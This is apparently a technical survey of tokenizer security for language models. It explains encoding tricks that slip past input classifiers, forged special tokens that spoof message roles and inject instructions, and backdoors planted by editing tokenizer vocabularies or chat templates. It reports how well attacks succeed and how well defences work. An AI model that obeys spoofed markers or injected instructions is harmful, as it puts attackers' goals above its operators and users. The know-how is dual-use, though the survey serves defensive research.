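Many services run a small classifier on each message before the chatbot receives it. The classifier often comes from an older model family with its own tokenizer and normalizer. BERT's usual preprocessing, for example, deletes zero-width characters that gpt-oss would receive. The classifier then evaluates a different token sequence from the one the chatbot processes. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) reports that classifiers misjudged altered text that the target model still understood, and that susceptibility varied with the type of tokenizer.

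### Short tokens as a warning sign

The tokenizer can also help detect disguised text. BPE creates long tokens only for strings that were common in its training data. If someone shifts every letter of a message by three places in the alphabet, "the" becomes "wkh", and few of the learned merges apply, so the message breaks into more and shorter tokens.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, turn this into a filter. They calculate

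CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

and flag a text if its CPT, or characters per token, falls below a threshold. One of their examples is a passage of 613 characters. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 128 tokens for the original and 294 for the version with shifted letters, so the CPT falls from 4.79 to 2.09. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter flags only the disguised version. The calculation costs almost nothing, because the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

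To test the filter, Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each one in five ways: shifted letters, reversed text, digits in place of letters they look like, binary code, and Base64, which represents data with 64 ordinary characters.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy | Ordinary prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
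| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |

The estimates in the last column follow from the published results for each disguise. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the accuracy was 99.6% for every disguise except reversed text, where it was 99.4%. The four identical scores most likely arose because the filter caught practically all texts of those kinds and made its errors on the same ordinary prompts each time. If each test used equal numbers of ordinary and disguised prompts, an overall error rate of 0.4% means that the filter flagged 0.8% of the ordinary ones.

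That rate matters because most real prompts aren't disguised. Among a million ordinary prompts, the filter would raise about 8,000 false alarms. If there were also 100 disguised prompts and the filter caught them all, only about one alarm in 80 would be for a disguised prompt. The true error rate may also be higher, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on this dataset and don't describe testing them on a separate set of prompts.

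### Code, other languages and short messages

The published tests didn't include code. Roberts and colleagues found that Python code and essays have the most characters per token (CPT) of their eight kinds of text, so a whole program would probably pass. Single lines are less predictable. "return 2026" has eleven characters, so its CPT is 2.75 with four tokens and 1.83 with six. The line passes Llama's threshold but fails those of GPT-4o and Qwen3. A long column of numbers would always fail with Qwen3's tokenizer, which makes each digit a separate token.

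Zychlinski and Kainan report that the filter recognises disguised texts as short as about three tokens. But it can also flag harmless short messages. "OK" has two characters, so its CPT can't exceed 2, and the filter would flag it at all four thresholds. The sum "2 + 2 = 4" has a CPT of 1.29 with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

Other languages cause the most serious errors. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) gives token counts for a request for a train ticket to Tokyo in seven languages. Counting the characters as well gives the CPT. (GPT-5 has the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so the threshold of 2.92 applies to it.)

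| Language | Characters | GPT-4 tokens | GPT-5 tokens | CPT with GPT-4 | CPT with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 13 | 13 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| French | 67 | 19 | 15 | 3.53 | 4.47 |
| Russian | 54 | 28 | 14 | 1.93 | 3.86 |
| Arabic | 43 | 34 | 19 | 1.26 | 2.26 |
| Japanese | 22 | 28 | 17 | 0.79 | 1.29 |
| Mandarin | 13 | 15 | 12 | 0.87 | 1.08 |

With GPT-5's tokenizer, the filter would flag the Arabic, Japanese and Mandarin sentences. The Russian sentence would pass easily, but with GPT-4's tokenizer it has a lower CPT than the disguised English passage above. The filter would also flag Hindi with Qwen's tokenizer, which averages about one character per token in Devanagari, according to Arimbur and colleagues.

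Zychlinski and Kainan acknowledge the problem for Chinese and Arabic and propose a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer. The check decodes each token separately, adds up the lengths of the results, and divides the sum by the length of the text. For English text, this ratio is exactly 1. The three characters 你好吗 need six GPT-2 tokens, and each decodes to at least one character (often the replacement character �), so the ratio is at least 2. A ratio above 1 indicates a script that the CPT threshold doesn't suit, and the service can exempt the text. But Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised Chinese or Arabic, so the exemption leaves those languages without a tested filter.

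The second check also can't help a rare language with a Latin alphabet. Mizo needs 1.81 times as many GPT-4o tokens as English. If a Mizo text had as many characters as the English passage with a CPT of 4.79, its CPT would be about 2.65, and the filter would flag it.

Partly disguised prompts are harder to detect because the ordinary text raises the average CPT. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest calculating CPT in a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. Small windows find short disguised passages, but they also isolate every harmless sum, date or product code in a long document. For example, no five-token window in "2 + 2 = 4" has a CPT above 1.4.

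Light alterations may escape both versions. Roberts and colleagues found that the number of characters per token (CPT) falls steadily as more of a text's characters are randomly replaced, so a few homoglyphs have little effect. If five altered characters each added three tokens to the 613-character passage, its CPT would drop only to 4.29. The filter also can't detect a harmful request in plain English. It works best as a first check that takes little compute and flags unusual messages for closer inspection, with a separate threshold for each tokenizer and language. A tokenizer update like the one in Opus 4.7 would make the old thresholds invalid.

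### Checking the text or checking the IDs

A service can reduce the mismatch between classifier and chatbot by normalizing each message before passing it to the classifier. This works with any classifier and doesn't depend on the chatbot's vocabulary. But normalization leaves homoglyphs and most invisible characters in place, and it can change the meaning of a text. If the service still sends the original message to the chatbot, the chatbot also receives text that the classifier hasn't checked.

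The alternative is to tokenize the message once and give the same IDs to both models. Differences in normalizers, software versions or chat templates then can't cause the classifier to check a different input from the one the chatbot answers. However, the classifier must share the chatbot's vocabulary, so changing the tokenizer requires training a new classifier. Where that is too expensive, the service can decode the final IDs and give the resulting text to an ordinary classifier. That text includes any changes made by the template or normalizer, although the classifier still splits it with its own tokenizer.

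Two models given the same token IDs may not process them equally well. In experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, splitting text into single characters hurt the small Qwen3-0.6B far more than Qwen3-30B, although both have the same vocabulary. A small classifier could likewise fail on fragments that a large chatbot handles correctly, so it needs to be trained on unusual tokenizations or given a normalized copy of the message alongside the exact IDs.

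## Do special tokens prove who is speaking?

A chat model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the output of its tools as one sequence of token IDs. Special tokens and role names such as "user" or "tool" mark who is speaking. If someone can write those markers into a web page or an email that the model reads, part of that text can pass for a message from the user.

Impersonation is useful to an attacker because developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's system message outranks the user and the user outranks tool output. Many prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads, are written to persuade the model to ignore this ranking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that instead exploit the ranking by imitating a speaker the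 model obeys.

### Where a marker gets its authority

During instruction tuning, special tokens appear only at real message boundaries. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured the effect of this training. They put forged markers into a tool's output and encoded them in two ways, as reserved IDs and as ordinary tokens with the same text. Then they compared the model's scores for the tool the attacker wanted and the tool the user's task required.

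In the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the encoding made almost no difference. In the tuned version, the reserved IDs multiplied the odds of the attacker's tool by about 2,500. In the tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, they multiplied the odds by about 2 and 1.4, but in the base versions the ordinary tokens had produced the higher odds. Tuning therefore shifted all three models towards the reserved IDs, but by very different amounts.

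A marker's authority comes from its embedding. An attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 98.2% of cases when the markers had reserved IDs, but in only 39.8% when the same markers were ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues then kept the reserved positions but swapped the embedding there. The attack succeeded in 96.1% of cases with the embedding of a different special token, and in 98.4% with that of the nearest ordinary token. So on this model, an ordinary token can have the same effect as a reserved one if its embedding is close enough, but on Qwen3-8B, the nearest ordinary token did not restore the attack.

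### One encoder for the template and the message

The tokenizer turns every occurrence of a marker's string into its reserved ID, because it has no information about who wrote which part of the prompt. If a gpt-oss user types the string of the marker that opens a message, the default encoding gives it ID 200006, the same ID as the marker inserted by the template. Zhan and colleagues tested six markers in both user messages and tool output, and confirmed that vLLM 0.11.0 passes marker text on as reserved IDs.

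The condition from the first section, E(t) ∩ C = ∅, rules this out by requiring that no text t from an outsider encodes to any of the template's reserved IDs. A marker's own string is the simplest text that violates it. The condition covers every possible text, so a filter that passes thousands of tests may still fail it.

If a log stores the prompt as text, readers can't tell from it whether the condition held, because a forged marker looks the same whether the model received one reserved ID or six ordinary tokens.

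### What tokenizer libraries do with marker text

OpenAI's tiktoken raises an error by default if the text contains a special token's string. According to a comment in its source code (in a copy on GeneNetwork's server), outsiders could use such tokens to trick a model. The error is safe, but a service that relies on it can't process a harmless document that quotes a special token. torchtune, a fine-tuning library documented by PyTorch, turns off the error and has tiktoken encode the string as ordinary text.

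Other libraries recognise the markers by default. Hugging Face's tokenizers do so unless the programmer turns on split_special_tokens. The documentation of Gemma's library shows the ordinary encoding function taking a whole dialogue and turning its markers into reserved IDs. This default is convenient for experiments but unsafe for messages from strangers.

In Google's SentencePiece library, input text can produce "user-defined symbols" but not "control symbols". The notebook *sentencepiece python module example* recommends control symbols for finished products so that users can't change a program's behaviour by typing special tokens.

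Mistral AI's library avoids the problem by encoding each message separately and placing the marker IDs around the result. The Transformers library instead writes the whole conversation as one string before encoding it. Mistral AI's earliest models marked user messages with ordinary text. Its later tokenizers gave those markers their own IDs, which Mistral AI says makes models more robust against prompt injection.

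Customers of a hosted model usually send text and can't see which of these treatments it receives.

### An audit of 256 tokenizers

Yang and colleagues tested how many published tokenizers violate the condition. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub and discarded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the repository's own code. For each of the remaining 256, they ran sample conversations through the template to see which reserved IDs it used. They then put the strings for those IDs into a user message alone, within a sentence, repeated, surrounded by line breaks, and in several Unicode forms.

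All 256 tokenizers produced reserved IDs from the message, and 255 also did so through the chat-template function, which serving software normally calls.

With split_special_tokens turned on, as is usually advised, 56.6% of the tokenizers could still produce reserved IDs from a message. The share was 84.7% for Qwen's 59 tokenizers and 72.2% for DeepSeek's 18, but zero for Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's.

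The option fails because it splits only tokens that the tokenizer's files label as special. These labels are part of the list of added tokens, which anyone who controls the files can edit. If a developer adds a token without the label, the tokenizer still turns its string into a single ID. In 56.2% of the models, at least one of the template's markers lacked the label. The markers that most often lacked it were those for tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning, so the gap is largest where agents take in text from outside.

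A second count supports this finding. Zhan and colleagues found that 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face had tool or reasoning markers that the option missed. Because many of these models share a tokenizer, they also counted distinct configurations and found that 33 of 67 were affected. The two samples probably overlap heavily, but the researchers used different programs and slightly different criteria.

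Yang and colleagues also generated 16,415 variations of marker strings by changing case, adding spaces or invisible characters, and using different Unicode forms. By default, 27.3% of them still produced a reserved ID. With the option on, the share fell to 5.1%, but it was 18.3% for Qwen3.8-27B.

### Special tokens without a string

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, nameless tokenization, uses one encoder for messages and another route for the template's markers. A nameless token has an ID and an embedding, but no text that an encoder will turn into it. The method works as follows:

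1. Save the tokenizer and empty the table of added tokens, which it normally searches before BPE runs. Also remove the post-processor, which could add markers of its own.
2. Load the result as a second encoder with the same vocabulary and merges.
3. Run the chat template with a placeholder in place of each message.
4. Cut the resulting text at the markers, all of which must have come from the template, and write their reserved IDs directly.
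5. Put the messages back and encode everything between two markers in one piece with the second encoder.

The wrapped answer "2 + 2 = 4." still has the same fourteen IDs. If the message also contained a marker's string, that string would become several ordinary tokens. The method doesn't change the model. Step 5 keeps the template's own words and line breaks together with the message, so the method avoids the differences that arise when a program encodes neighbouring texts separately. On every prompt without an attack, the tokens matched the standard ones.

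Emptying the table is enough only if the reserved IDs are outside the base vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found five tool markers inside the base vocabulary of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, where BPE can still produce them. For such tokenizers, they use the graph of possible tokenizations from the first section, delete every arrow that carries a reserved ID, and take a shortest remaining route. A route always remains because the vocabulary has a token for each byte. But BPE wouldn't necessarily take a shortest route, so some ordinary text may get non-canonical tokens.

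A programmer might call the BPE stage directly to avoid the search for special tokens, but this also skips the normalizer and the pre-tokenizer. The call then drops leading spaces and some accents, and returns nothing for emoji. A test with marker strings wouldn't reveal the fault, because those strings contain only basic Latin characters.

### What cleaning the text costs

Services can instead change the message before encoding it. Stripping deletes marker strings, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping swaps their characters for full-width look-alikes. Yang and colleagues compared these methods on 296 ordinary tasks and on 200 questions about transcripts that quoted the model's own markers. For each question, the model had to copy the transcript exactly, write out the first marker, count the markers, or rewrite the text with the markers redacted. The table shows average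 accuracy for five models.

| Treatment | Ordinary tasks | Copy | First marker | Count | Redact | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Stripping | 89.1% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 89.0% | 0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 88.6% | 0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 88.9% | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

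No treatment noticeably affected ordinary tasks. The small differences came from gpt-oss-20b, whose answers varied slightly between identical runs. Standard tokenization did badly on the transcripts partly because a model that copies a marker may output the token ID that ends its answer. Nameless tokenization did best except on redaction, where it does no harm if the marker is already missing. The transcripts were artificial, so the results don't show how often real messages contain such text. The problem probably matters most to programmers who ask about logs or chat templates.

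Handlebars, a program that fills templates with data, can escape HTML automatically. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that people who build prompts with Handlebars implicitly rely on this escaping to protect message boundaries too. But HTML escaping rewrites angle brackets and leaves square brackets alone, so it can't protect a template whose markers use square brackets.

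### The look of a boundary and its ID

Nameless tokenization guarantees that outsiders can't write reserved IDs. To test how much this protects a model, Yang and colleagues added the same instruction to each of the 296 ordinary tasks, telling the model to ignore everything else and reply with a certain code. In one version, the instruction had nothing in front of it. In two others, it came after forged markers that closed the user's message, added a short answer from the assistant and opened a new user message. The system message described the task and did not mention attacks.

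| Model | No markers | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as reserved IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 62.4% | 92.8% | 99.9% |

On average, making text look like a boundary raised the attack's success rate by 30.4 percentage points, while using the reserved token IDs raised it by only 7.1. Attacks with misspelled markers also succeeded 93.0% of the time, so the exact string isn't necessary.

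These averages depend heavily on the attack. Four of the five models already followed the instruction at least 98% of the time with ordinary tokens, so the reserved IDs could add almost nothing for them, and nearly all of the 7.1 points came from Ministral. With a second instruction, a request for a "verification code", the look added 7.0 points and the reserved IDs subtracted 1.2.

Zhan and colleagues used a harder test and got a very different result. An agent read tool output containing a forged system message, and the attack succeeded if the agent called a harmful tool that the attacker had named. Splitting markers into ordinary tokens makes the prompt longer, so they split some ordinary words in the version with reserved IDs to make the lengths equal.

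| Model | Reserved IDs | Same text, ordinary tokens | Role names in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Reserved IDs added 58 to 60 points on three of these models. On Llama-3.1-8B they added 58 points here but only 0.3 in Yang and colleagues' test, where the attacker wanted only a harmless reply. Qwen3-8B was the exception, apparently because it detects from the text that a new message has begun. When Zhan and colleagues switched off its reasoning, the IDs added about 50 points.

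The effect was smaller in AgentDojo, a test in which agents carry out multi-step tasks and an attack must reach its goal to count. There, the IDs added 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B.

### Tool results and defensive instructions

The success of forged tool results depends more on the ID. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, they succeeded 33.1% of the time with standard tokenization and 7.4% with nameless tokenization. These figures cover only the two models whose templates have a role for tools. The attack almost never worked on Ministral in either condition, so the drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, where success fell from 66.2% to 14.5%.

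The IDs also matter more when the operator has warned the model. Yang and colleagues added a short warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore instructions in it. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded with this warning.

| Model | No markers | Forged turn, standard | Forged turn, nameless | Forged turn, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
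| Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0% | 99.0% | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% | 66.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly every plain injection but almost no forged turns. Nameless tokenization removed a large part of the forged turns' advantage. Stripping removed more, especially on Ministral, because it deletes the boundary's text as well as its token ID. A service that never needs to discuss chat templates may reasonably prefer stripping, provided its filter catches every special-token string.

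Without the warning, nameless tokenization made one attack more effective. Forged system messages succeeded 68.0% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% under standard tokenization, and on Llama the rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Reserved IDs put the injected instruction in a separate system message, which some models largely ignored, whereas ordinary tokens leave it inside the user's message, which the model is about to answer. Stripping, masking and escaping also raised the average success rate, to about 60% or more, so the increase isn't specific to nameless tokenization.

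An attacker who knows about the defence can also adapt. Zhan and colleagues searched for replacement markers made only of ordinary tokens. Against four models, attacks using the best replacements came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the success rate without any defence. For three of the models, these replacements had embeddings close to those of the real markers, which is consistent with the embedding experiment on Llama.

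### Why models accept imitations

The audit shows that open-weight tokenizers allow special tokens in message content by default. These tokens are intended never to appear there, and Edelman and colleagues write that they never can. Hosted models can be fooled even by imitation markers that, according to the researchers, the tokenizer treats as ordinary text.

They tested such imitations in part of AgentDojo and compared how often a model carried out a malicious request when it came from a tool's output and when it came from the user. GPT-5.4 complied in 47.8% of cases when the request came from the tool and 49.8% when it came from the user. For Claude Opus 5 the rates were 29.7% and 28.6%, and for Claude Opus 4.8 they were 22.0% and 34.8%. In a simpler test with harmless requests, the imitations succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was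 72.5%. The attacker could insert any text into the tool's output, which many real tools don't allow.

A model could avoid the mistake by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name after it, which a two-layer network can do. But in ordinary training data, the style of a message and anything that looks like a marker predict the speaker almost as well, so training only weakly favors the reliable method.

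Edelman and colleagues asked models who had written a passage. Fake markers often misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the passage's style rarely did. Style misled GPT-5.4 more often. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style. This worked, but imitations of Qwen's own markers still fooled it. Training against fake markers gave no protection against misleading style.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

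Training on the instruction hierarchy teaches a model whom to obey, but it relies on the model correctly identifying who wrote each message. If a forged message passes for the user's, a model that follows the hierarchy better may even be easier for an attacker to control. This training therefore can't replace a safe encoder.

StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only instructions in the first. It also filters markers out of the data, which has the drawbacks described above. Its successor, SecAlign, uses preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhan and colleagues suggest testing such models with identical text in both encodings, to see whether the training stops them from treating reserved IDs as authoritative or only makes them less likely to follow suspicious wording.

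Role embeddings are a more direct solution. The server adds a signal to each token's embedding that marks the token's source. It takes the source from its own records, so nothing in the text can change the signal. Edelman and colleagues note that the papers proposing such designs did not test them on forged special tokens. Yang and colleagues ran that test on three versions of one model: one without separation, one with a source signal on every token (ISE), and one that represents instructions and data differently throughout (ASIDE). The arrows point from standard to nameless tokenization.

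| Training | Accuracy without attack (standard) | Forged user turn | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | 86.1% | 61.1% → 60.8% | 98.0% → 66.6% |
| ISE | 85.1% | 26.0% → 2.0% | 20.6% → 63.2% |
| ASIDE | 74.7% | 0% → 0.3% | 0% → 0% |

ASIDE made the tokenizer's defence unnecessary in this test, but it lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. ISE lowered accuracy by only one point and worked well with nameless tokenization against forged user turns, but the combination was three times as vulnerable to forged system messages as ISE alone. Developers therefore need to test the two defences together, since neither result can be predicted from the other.

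The server's records can also help detect attacks. Edelman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict for each token whether the model treats it as tool output. If the probe indicates that the model is treating part of a tool's output as a user message, the server raises an alarm. The probe separated attacks from clean text almost perfectly, although its training conversations consisted of random tokens and contained no attacks. Asking the model who wrote each passage was less reliable, because the injected text could include instructions to answer wrongly. The probe can't detect an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone.

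## Can a tokenizer's files be trusted, and what can they prove?

The tokenizer's files contain the labels that control which strings become reserved IDs, along with almost everything else that determines the tokens. Anyone who can edit those files can change what a model receives and what its users see.

| Component | What an edit can change |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The ID of a fragment, and the text that an ID decodes to |
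| Merge list | How words split into tokens |
| Normalizer and pre-tokenizer pattern | Which characters reach BPE, and where it can join them |
| Added tokens and their labels | Which strings become reserved IDs |
| Chat template | The markers between messages, and any text the template adds |

These components usually come as a few small text files. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in separate, much larger files. The weights refer to IDs, not strings, so if an edit gives a word a different ID, the model treats it as a different word, even though the weights and their checksum haven't changed.

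### Swapping two IDs

In the toy vocabulary, "low" has ID 6 and "er" has ID 7. If someone swaps these two numbers in the file, "lower" encodes to [7, 6], which a model trained with the original file treats as "erlow". The swap also affects output, so if the model generates [6, 7] for "lower", the user sees "erlow".

Two obvious checks miss the swap. Encoding "lower" and decoding the result still gives "lower", because both steps use the edited file. Asking the model to repeat the word also gives "lower", because the model copies [7, 6] and the decoder turns those IDs back into the word. Comparing the IDs with those of the reference tokenizer reveals the swap.

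NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes a BERT tokenizer in which one entry was edited to give "deny" the same ID as "allow". The model then receives "deny all unauthorized users" as an instruction to allow them. A program could find this edit by looking for duplicate IDs, but swapping the two words' IDs would create no duplicates. In either case, a log that stores only text would show nothing wrong with the input.

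### Research on tampered files

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, altered the vocabularies of nine models without changing the weights. In one method, they swapped the entries of chosen words with those of other words, such as positive adjectives with negative ones. This made sentiment classifiers give the answer the attacker wanted for 78% to 87% of the sentences containing a chosen word. Performance on ordinary test data fell by less than one point on average.

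The success rates on one of the two sentiment datasets are all multiples of 1/32, so they probably come from only 32 sentences. Models that label names failed on the chosen names every time, which is unsurprising because they no longer received the names' tokens. An exchange could be noticed because the model also misreads the replacement words.

Later research covers models that write text or use tools. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) changed the string for a single token ID, which altered the model's decoded output. The model still predicted the same ID, but a tool connected to it could receive a different command. The edit worked in three common file formats. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models derived from the altered one inherit the edit. Divyanshu demonstrated individual cases and did not measure how often such edits succeed.

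Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that tampering can also raise costs by making the same text use two or three times as many tokens.

An attacker can do more with the chat template because it is a small program that runs at every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) edited the templates of 18 models so that a certain phrase in a user's message made the template add a hidden instruction. The models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, with no measurable loss otherwise. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases on two models but only 19% on a third. Filters that check the user's message can't find the instruction because it comes from the template.

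*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 100% with a similar attack on nine models. In both studies, the security checks on Hugging Face's hub failed to flag the altered files. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to look for malicious templates, but it found only a small fraction.

Some tampering stays inactive until a developer moves the tokenizer to another model and calculates new embeddings for its tokens. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes a token that does no harm in the original model but causes malicious output after such a transplant. The paper assumes that the attacker can edit the tokenizer and add one embedding, so this attack does change the weights slightly. Testing the original model would not reveal the attack.

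### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

The table shows which protections can detect or prevent an altered tokenizer file in four situations. It assumes the user checks the files when the program loads them.

| Who altered the file | Checksum of the weights | Pinned version | Publisher's signature on all files | Comparison with a trusted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who replaced the public files after the user chose a version | no | yes | yes | yes |
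| Someone with access to the user's disk | no | no | yes | yes |
| A third party who republished the model | no | no | yes | yes |
| The original publisher | no | no | no | no |

A hash of the tokenizer file detects any change to it, but only if the user has the right hash from a trustworthy source. As *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out, a checksum supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the file is harmless. Anyone who alters a file can publish the new hash with it.

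Finding the right hash is especially hard for GGUF, a format that puts the weights, vocabulary and template in one file. According to Fogel and colleagues, developers typically release the full weights and rely on volunteers to make the smaller GGUF versions. The developer then has no official hash for the file people download.

A hash checked only at download would miss later changes to the tokenizer's files. NVIDIA warns that an attacker can edit the copy on a user's disk, for example when a programming notebook starts.

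Pinning a version prevents unnoticed updates from the public hub. *B615*, a rule in the Python security scanner Bandit, flags downloads that don't specify an exact commit. A branch or tag name isn't enough, because an attacker can reuse the name for malicious files. By default, the loader in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* won't load a model without a pinned version. But pinning also preserves any faults in the chosen version, deliberate or accidental, until somebody updates the pin.

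A publisher can sign the entire package by listing every file with its hash in a manifest and signing the manifest. Changing even one merge then makes the check fail. Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of an open-source library for this. The signature format from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, explicitly includes tokenizers and configuration files. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. According to HiddenLayer, a security company, Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format. Fogel and colleagues note, however, that GGUF files circulate without signatures.

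A valid signature proves who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that they are harmless. An attacker can sign an altered package under another name, so the user has to check that the signer is the expected publisher. The signature also doesn't cover the software on the user's computer, and that software's Unicode tables can affect the tokens.

### Comparison with known outputs

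A vocabulary is finite, so a program can decode every ID with both the suspect file and a trusted copy and find every entry whose text has changed. The program should also compare the merges, the pattern, the normalizer and the added tokens, since edits to these can change the encoding without changing what any ID decodes to.

Sample texts are less reliable for detecting a targeted edit. If the affected word occurs in one sentence in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random sentences has only about a 10% chance of including it. Ordinary conversations are also unlikely to expose a template change that takes effect only when a particular phrase appears.

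Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a template line by line with the publisher's version. This makes added instructions visible, but it also flags the legitimate changes that companies often make. A scanner that looks only for typical attack code would raise fewer false alarms, but attackers can disguise the code.

A user without a trusted copy can compare the tokenizer with copies from other models that use the same one. Zhang and Cao found many identical copies of popular tokenizers, so an altered copy of one would stand out. But matching copies prove little if they all come from the same altered file.

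A tokenizer's files can be intact even when an attacker has manipulated the tokens a model produces. *FragToken* (2026) describes an attack that fine-tunes a model to write its answers in more tokens than necessary. The visible text stays largely the same, but each answer costs more to produce. The tokenizer is unchanged, so every check on its files passes.

### What merge order reveals about training data

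BPE training merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens at each step, so the merge list preserves information about the tokenizer's training text. Hayase and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders can use the list to estimate the share of each category, such as a language or code, in that text (described in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026).

Suppose category i makes up a share αᵢ of the text, and a pair p occurs cᵢ(p) times per million characters in that category, after all earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged p when it could have merged q, then

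Σ αᵢcᵢ(p) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(q).

The outsider counts the pairs in sample texts from each category and looks for shares that satisfy the inequalities. Take a tokenizer trained only on English and code, with these invented counts per million characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| two spaces | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| t + h | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| ) + ; | 0 | 14,000 |

Let α be the share of code, and suppose the tokenizer merged the pairs in the order shown. It merged two spaces before t + h, so 1,000(1 − α) + 30,000α ≥ 20,000(1 − α) + 2,000α, which means α is at least 40%. Similarly, it merged t + h before the closing bracket and semicolon, so α is at most 62.5%. A real merge list has many thousands of such comparisons, which can narrow the range considerably. The estimate still depends on having samples that resemble the original data and on including the right categories.

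Sawada and Goyal propose encoding text without the merge list, partly so that developers don't have to reveal it. However, token IDs often follow the order of the merges, as 5, 6 and 7 do in the toy vocabulary, so withholding the list hides little unless the developer also renumbers the vocabulary and reorders the model's embeddings to match.

### Rare tokens and particular datasets

An outsider may also want to know whether a particular dataset, such as the text of one website, was in the training data. Rare tokens are the most informative. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to enter the vocabulary, and it appears 400 times on the website. If it appears 700 times in the rest of the training data, it becomes a token only if the developers included the website. If it appears 50,000 times in the rest, it becomes a token either way, so its presence in the vocabulary is not evidence that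 the website was included.

The outsider doesn't know these background counts. RTAM-Fusion, the method that Jain and colleagues propose, estimates them with "shadow" tokenizers:

1. Train up to 20 tokenizers on random halves of a similar collection of websites, recording which sites went into each.
2. Call a token rare if few of these tokenizers have it.
3. Encode the website with the tokenizer under investigation and measure what share of the resulting tokens is rare.
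4. Subtract the average share from shadow tokenizers that did not include the website.
5. Combine the result with two other measures of rarity into a score.

Jain and colleagues tested this on 4,133 websites from C4, a public collection of English web text, with half of the sites in the training data. The table's second column gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen included site scores higher than an excluded one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The last two columns show how many included sites each method found when it wrongly flagged 1% of the excluded ones. Vocabulary Overlap, an earlier method by Tong and colleagues, counts how many of a site's distinctive tokens are in the vocabulary.

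| Vocabulary size | AUC, RTAM-Fusion | Included sites found, RTAM-Fusion | Included sites found, Vocabulary Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 36.8% | 34.6% |

RTAM-Fusion had the higher AUC at every size, but it found fewer sites at 1% false positives with the smaller vocabularies.

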